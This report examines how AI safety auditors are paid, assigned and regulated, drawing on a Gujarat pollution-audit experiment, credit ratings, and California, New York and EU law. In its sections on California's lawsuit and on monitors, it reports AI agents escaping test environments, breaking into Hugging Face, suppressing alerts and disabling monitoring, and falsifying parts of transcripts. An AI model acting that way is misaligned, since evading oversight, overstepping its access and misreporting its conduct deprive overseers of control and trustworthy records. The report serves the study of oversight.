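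A reformer could stop Halden from dropping its auditor or make exposure more likely. An experiment in India did both.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), farmers had sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered outside audits.

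The plants hired and paid their own auditors, although a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, which was less than it cost to visit most plants three times and analyse the samples. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

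Working with the state regulator, the four economists ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants into a reformed system, while the other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
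- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors. This let the economists compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

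| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

In the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just below the limit because these showed a plant as compliant without looking suspiciously good.

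Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When working in the reformed system, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, puts the reduction at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants in the usual system. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

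Better audits reduced pollution where the regulator was ready to punish the violations they revealed. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small breaches.

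### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but it can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses. Every plant in the reformed group got the same treatment, and there were too few plants to test each part alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still skip the tests. With re-checks but no random assignment, they would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

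The study has weaker evidence for two parts of the reform, the bonuses and the re-checks. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Under the usual system, audit firms also reported more accurately at plants that had recently been re-checked. The study has no comparable evidence for random assignment or central payment, the two parts that people most often propose for AI.

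In 2015, Gujarat permanently adopted fixed fees and random assignment for auditors. Plants pay a set price, and software picks the auditor so that neither plants nor officials can choose. But 3ie found that the state had not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019, so Gujarat runs a version of the reform that the experiment never tested. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the scheme but kept their own rules, partly because they had no system of outside auditors to build on.

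### Credit ratings before 2008

Bond sellers usually choose and pay the credit rating agencies that grade their bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could shop for the grade they wanted, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists recalls in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

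Many people with no client to please also failed to foresee the fall in house prices, so a bad forecast doesn't prove bias. Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the grades that two agencies gave the same companies, where investors paid one agency and the companies themselves paid the other. The grades differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them.

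The reforms that followed mostly left sellers to choose and pay the rating agencies. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for their work upfront, which made their income depend less on giving the most attractive grade. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated and exposed agencies to more lawsuits. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to some kinds of bond, but the final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea instead, and the commission never set up the board.

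*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no sign that the law had made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, apparently to protect themselves. Punishing an auditor for missing problems can make it more cautious without making its judgments more accurate.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR relies on donations. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR says OpenAI did not pay it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, though developers give it free use of models that it would otherwise have to pay for.

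Other evaluators rely on clients or investors for funding. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, but it also said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Vals AI, a startup that builds benchmarks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. A startup with investors needs paying customers, and AI developers have a lot of money to spend.

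Campaigners for audits also have backers with interests. Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits but doesn't carry them out. Its donors include an AI insurer, which is writing standards that auditors could check companies against, and current and former employees of frontier developers (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The insurer stands to gain if audits become common, and some of the employees may own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited.

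People also move between developers and evaluators. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Others go in the opposite direction, and Kahn notes that people with the skills to audit AI companies often get lucrative offers from those companies.

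Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in philosophy, political science or economics. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer, whoever pays their salary now.

### Pressure without a fee

METR shows that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still feel pressure. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in, and she asked what they avoid saying as a result.

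METR has partly answered her by admitting that good relations were one reason it left some minor, weakly supported criticisms out of its Frontier Risk Report. Its critical May review of Anthropic shows that the pressure has limits. But readers see only the criticism METR published, so they can't judge how much it held back.

A company may have more power over an evaluator by controlling access than by paying a fee. If OpenAI stopped paying an evaluator, a donor could replace the money, but nobody else can supply OpenAI's training records. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided. One reason is size, as METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff while the leading developers employ thousands.

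### Donations

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on company fees, but the company still decides which evaluators get access and whether to invite them back. Donors may also favour evaluators who study risks the donors already worry about, and they can lose interest.

Donations might not pay for enough auditors either. AVERI's target was $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, keeping 20 auditors at each of ten developers would cost about $93 million a year, more than all the commitments METR announced in August. METR also raised that money in a year when AI safety was constantly in the news.

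### A levy

A levy would make developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the auditors. This could provide a steadier income than donations, and no single company could cut off an auditor's money. Siegel-Singh and Anthropic both favour pooled funding. The levy would need a law and a trustworthy body to run the fund, and developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

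A levy would achieve little if companies could still choose their auditors. The Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment, so it doesn't show that central payment alone would do much. The researchers also raised the money themselves, so the experiment didn't test a fund that the audited industry pays for.

In November 2026 an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed that companies pay a surcharge on their auditors' fees. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, not to the auditors, CalMatters reports.

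The surcharge could even encourage cheap audits. If the rate were 10%, for example, a company would owe $200,000 on a thorough $2 million audit but only $50,000 on a superficial $500,000 one. A charge based on revenue would avoid this problem.

### Assignment by the state

The panel also suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the panel's call for compulsory independent testing. Together, these measures would stop companies from rewarding lenient auditors with more work. The evidence from Gujarat supports assigning auditors more strongly than it supports donations or a levy alone, though only as part of a package.

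AI evaluators are harder to assign than pollution auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that measured the same pollutants by the same methods, so one could easily replace another. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier developer, and they specialise. If only one of four available evaluators understood biological weapons, a random draw would send one without that expertise to a biology audit three times in four. Officials could instead match evaluators to tasks by skill, but companies could then lobby the officials for a more lenient evaluator.

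Frequent reassignment would also waste expertise. An auditor may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and a new auditor would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

Assigned auditors might also get less help from staff. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Losing that help would matter, since METR learned much of what it knows about Anthropic from people who helped willingly. But a company can withdraw voluntary help just when an auditor finds something embarrassing. A state could assign auditors for the required checks, give them a legal right to the records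 they need, and leave companies free to invite other evaluators for further work.

### Cooling-off periods

AB 1405, one of California's new auditor laws, includes a narrow version of the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues want for people who move between developers and auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit firm may not assign people to examine anything they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. This stops people from auditing their own recent work, but it doesn't restrain an auditor who hopes to join the company next.

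Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the research on credit ratings tested cooling-off periods. Gujarat did have a related rule, the three-year cap on auditing the same plant, which also aimed to keep auditors from getting too close to their clients. With that cap in force, auditors in the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the pollution limit.

Waiting periods would take skilled people out of a small field. A former OpenAI engineer may know which tests the staff distrust and where to look for the training records, but much of that knowledge could be out of date after a year. If auditors also had to wait before joining a developer, some capable people would go straight to the developer instead. Evaluators could pay departing staff during the wait, but a small nonprofit would struggle to do this for many people.

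### Checking the auditor's work

Re-checks could reveal whether auditors did their work properly, whereas changing who chooses, pays or employs them doesn't. Re-checks should be possible for parts of an AI audit. For example, a second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same saved version of a model, without the first evaluator knowing in advance which tests would be repeated.

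This would work better for tests with a clear score than for broad judgements about catastrophic risk, on which two careful evaluators might reasonably disagree. It would also take up scarce experts' time and let more people see a company's secrets. But it could change an auditor's incentives a lot. If Halden's auditor faced a 20% chance of a re-check that would expose the problem it was hiding, hiding the problem would cost it $1 million on average and save it an expected $300,000.

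## What do laws require of AI companies and their auditors?

Few companies would volunteer for random re-checks or for an auditor they can't choose, so reforms like Gujarat's usually need a law. Lawmakers have four tools for this, which news reports often confuse. A duty to be audited makes a company let outsiders examine it. Rules for auditors determine who may examine it and how. A duty to disclose makes the company publish or report information, whether or not anyone has checked it. Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing people who report a danger. By late 2026 California had disclosure duties, rules for auditors and whistleblower protection, but no law that made a frontier developer hire an auditor.

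### What developers must disclose

California's main disclosure law for frontier developers is *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Newsom approved on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by stating that none were.

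Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that part of the definition would not cover the break-in.

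New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets binding rules, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California's | 10²⁵ operations |
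| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Halden, the invented company, stood to gain $50 million from an early release and had a 25% chance of exposure, so a $1 million fine would add only $250,000 to its expected loss. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million in fines.

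### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models would probably not be covered, since METR wasn't checking compliance with any law.

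To register, auditors tell the agency which standards they apply and why they consider their methods reliable, but they don't have to pass a test. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement.

The independence rules are more substantial. Auditors may not examine their own work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest beyond an ordinary audit fee. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the company until the audit ends. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban.

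The auditor's report must give the scope of the audit, its results, possible remedies for any faults, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access. Such a list would have helped readers of several reports that evaluators have published. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, and the act does not require either of them to publish it. If Halden's auditor found that managers had ignored the memo about nerve agents, it would have to tell Halden and keep its records for ten years, but the public might never find out.

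An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a warning and a chance to correct the violation. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accounting firms can instead follow their profession's standards on independence and reporting.

The other law adds a higher tier of auditor. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), auditors can apply to become "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, methods and how they handle conflicts of interest, and it must have procedures for suspending them over failings such as false statements or poor cybersecurity. These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. But a company can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, as in Gujarat's usual system.

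These organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding. If they redact anything, they must describe what they removed and why. The report doesn't have to include their findings about any company.

Neither law requires an audit. SB 813 expressly makes audits optional for AI companies, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive it offers applies in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit that met the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think courts may count an audit in the company's favour, though they find the phrase unclear. An audit could also hurt the company's defence, because a critical report is good evidence that managers knew about a danger. A company that expects criticism may therefore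 prefer not to commission one.

### Where audits are compulsory

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law in July 2026 and requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). A developer could still release several models between audits.

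The EU's Code bases outside assessment on the model rather than a fixed schedule. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose a large-scale risk, in addition to running its own tests. The company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

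The exception for failed searches is reasonable because very few organisations can do this work, but it also gives companies little reason to help the field grow. A developer that offers poor access and a tight deadline may get no qualified applicants. The Code partly makes up for this through commitments by signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their models after release and not to sue those who follow the rules.

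Companies can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

### California's order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency earlier deadlines. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028. It must open the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than before. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

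The order also asked for advice on four possible changes to the law:

- making large developers host verification organisations on site for regular audits
- having those organisations verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would keep testing
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control

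The order put no new duty on any company, because orders of this kind instruct state agencies. The headline of NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley* (2026) said that California had mandated a kill switch for all new models, but the article says only that the order would "advance the creation" of one.

The agency, advised by four outside experts, released its recommendations in November. The governor's office summarised them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and use. California would license the testers and might assign them to companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that testers would give regulators their findings without redactions. Companies could no longer control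 what the regulator learned from the testers, though they could still keep secrets from the public.

State officials could also order a company to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. The time limit for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

All this needs legislation. CalMatters reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention compulsory audits in the part of his statement it quotes. The proposals also cover only catastrophic risk, so they would not help someone an AI system had unfairly rejected for a job.

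### The White House accord and the case against mandates

President Trump prefers to let companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

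One argument for this approach is that the government already has enough power. According to NDTV Profit, Trump said that the United States has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that more guardrails could make the country lose its lead over China. California's later lawsuit against OpenAI supports his point about existing powers, since it relied on general laws not written for AI. But those laws mostly work after something has gone wrong. The risk of losing the lead to China depends on how much a rule slows a company down. A developer could lose its lead by building a dangerous model more slowly, but probably not by letting in a few auditors.

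A more practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit AI well. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier draft of AB 1405 was "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal. Ajeya Cotra of METR has made a similar point about the science. A bad compulsory audit could be worse than none if it gave false assurance. But standards seldom develop before anybody has to use them, and companies have little reason to pay for the work unless they must. To address this, SB 813 would require the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts to identify standards.

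Self-regulation can also move faster than a legislature. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators less than two months after signing the accord. But a company can leave a voluntary accord when complying becomes expensive, and even a company that wants to keep its promise may worry that a less careful competitor will overtake it. A law that applies to all companies removes that worry, at least in the places it covers.

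### A compulsory audit in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using AI software to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for later violations, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation.

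The auditor calculates the rate at which the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies by publishing the figure.

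For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had posted the required documents. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice for candidates.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have decided that its managers rely mainly on their own judgement, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see how managers use the scores. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

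Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been that fair, but an employer whose audit went badly also had an incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to it and publish nothing.

In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the state's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

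The city relied on complaints that few people were in a position to make. A candidate whom the software has rejected may never learn that the employer used it, particularly if the employer also failed to post the notice. The city could easily have avoided some of this by requiring employers that claim an exemption to file a short explanation, so that outsiders could tell an exempt employer from one that had done nothing, and by planning its own inspections.

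Frontier AI laws have an advantage because they cover few developers and a revenue threshold leaves less room for interpretation than "substantially assists". They could still fail in the same way if regulators wait for complaints about systems that only the company can see.

### Who may speak up

Inspectors who can't see inside a company rely on its employees for information. SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and keep them informed of its response.

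This goes beyond many whistleblower laws, which protect people only when they report that somebody has broken the law. A good deal of what worries AI safety staff is legal. But SB 53 has several gaps:

- **Other staff.** An engineer in another department who comes across the problem by chance is not covered.
- **Contractors and former employees.** They aren't covered either, though the November proposals would include them.
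- **The audience.** The act protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or to an outside evaluator such as METR.
- **The harm.** A catastrophic risk means an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Chatbot rules that put children at risk would probably not qualify.

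SB 53 would protect the Halden safety tester who wrote the memo if they sent it to the attorney general, but not if they gave it to Reuters. It would not protect a contractor who had helped with the tests in either case. Other laws might protect either of them, but few people want to risk their jobs without knowing whether they are protected.

AB 1405 bars an audit firm from punishing employees who report that the firm itself has broken the act's rules. But if the firm has followed the rules, the act doesn't protect an employee who tells the state that the company under audit is hiding something dangerous.

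European law is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former workers, and it lets people go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI built and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He brought the case under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

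Much of the case comes from information that was already public. According to NPR, the complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, among other reports. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two disclosures that Bonta cites against the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

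The state also learned things that no journalist or evaluator had published. It had been investigating OpenAI since at least September, when Bonta said he was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. Most may not have been attacks, since an agent can escape its test environment without breaking into anything.

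The complaint also alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. It says that OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. An evaluator would need the company's internal records to discover a delay like that. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

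OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, with detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He added that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have.

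His complaint raises a real difficulty, because a company's lawyers may advise it to publish less if its candid reports become evidence against it. California is considering a wider duty to report incidents, which would reduce this problem because a company that kept quiet would also be breaking the law.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it objects to. But an injunction may matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Even before a verdict,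 the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, including people OpenAI has not approved for questioning.

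## Can several imperfect checks add up to grounds for trust?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI combined the company's disclosures with what state investigators learned by asking questions. No single check on AI companies is reliable, so it matters how much several of them can achieve together.

### Adding up detection rates

Suppose a newspaper, a campaign group and an auditor each catch 30% of the violations at an AI company. If their chances of catching any given violation are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they catch about 66%.

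Now suppose that half of all violations leave no evidence that any of the three checks can reach, perhaps because the only records are on a server that the company shows to nobody. Each check still catches 30% of all violations, which is 60% of the reachable ones. The chance that all three miss a reachable violation is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch about 94% of the reachable half, or 47% of all violations.

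That difference can change how the company behaves. If a violation gains the company 10 and exposure would lose it 20, the expected loss is about 13 at a 66% detection rate, so the violation isn't worthwhile. At 47% the expected loss falls to 9.4, which is less than the gain, so the company comes out ahead by committing the violation. The table shows what happens with a fourth check of the same quality.

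| | One check | Three checks | Four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violations within reach | 30% | 66% | 76% |
| Half of violations within reach | 30% | 47% | 49% |

If half the violations are out of reach, no number of checks can catch more than 50%. Better access would help more than another checker. If three-quarters of violations were within reach and each check caught 60% of those, three checks together would catch 70% of all violations, enough to deter the company again.

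Even the 47% figure is optimistic because it is an average. A company that knows which records outsiders can't see can limit its violations to the areas those records cover, where the chance of exposure is zero.

### What a clean report is worth

Another invented example shows how much a clean report should reassure people. Of 100 developers, 20 have a serious problem. An evaluator finds 60% of serious problems and raises a false alarm about 10% of developers that have none. Eight of the 20 developers with a problem therefore get a clean report, as do 72 of the other 80. That makes 80 clean reports in total, 8 of them wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance that a developer has a serious problem from 20% to 10%.

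A reader who believed the evaluator caught 95% of serious problems would put the remaining chance at about 1.4% instead of 10%. This false assurance can arise without anybody lying, and it does harm if customers or officials drop precautions they would have kept at 10%.

A second clean report, from an evaluator with the same error rates, would lower the chance to just under 5% if the two evaluators made their mistakes independently. If the second evaluator read the same documents, used the same methods and missed the same things, the chance would stay at 10%. More checks also produce more false alarms. Three independent evaluators, each with a 10% false alarm rate, would between them accuse 27% of the developers that had done nothing wrong.

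### Why monitors miss the same things

The most obvious cause of correlated failure is that the company controls everyone's access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, describes how two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and its own handling of the incident was out of scope. OpenAI also wrote a report, drawing partly on METR's work. Where the two reports agree, they may be relying on the same OpenAI records. In those records, the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR noticed, but an investigator who didn't would have repeated the agents' version of events.

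The field is also small, so one organisation's mistake can affect several developers. Gemini's three break-ins and the attacks on real systems by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all happened during exercises run by the security firm Irregular. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue. The firm has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

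The four companies' containment failures were not independent, because they stemmed largely from one supplier, Irregular, leaving its tests connected to the internet. The companies announced their incidents separately, so a newspaper reader might have counted four independent warnings about AI models escaping control. The models' conduct still matters, because they went on to attack real organisations. In August, Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

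Monitors can share money, staff and sources too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors recruited from AI companies may still own shares in them, which they often can't sell for some time. Monitors with similar careers and the same few donors may also agree too readily about which risks deserve attention. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that giving auditors a desk alongside a company's employees is a recipe for "cultural capture".

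A frightened workforce can weaken several checks at once. After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also reports that OpenAI disputed his account of the dismissals. If Balesni is right that employees are afraid to speak, reporters, evaluators and regulators would all lose the same sources.

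Evaluators also face the same scientific limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. If two evaluators use the same kind of artificial scenario, and models behave differently in real use, both evaluators will be wrong.

### When AI does the checking

Many monitors now use AI tools to read more material than people could. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". It used about $400,000 in free credits for the work. OpenAI also raised the limits on how fast METR could send requests, so OpenAI's models presumably did much of the reading.

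Using several models to check each other helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges, and found that the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They calculated that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same answer:

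Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to only 4.6. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

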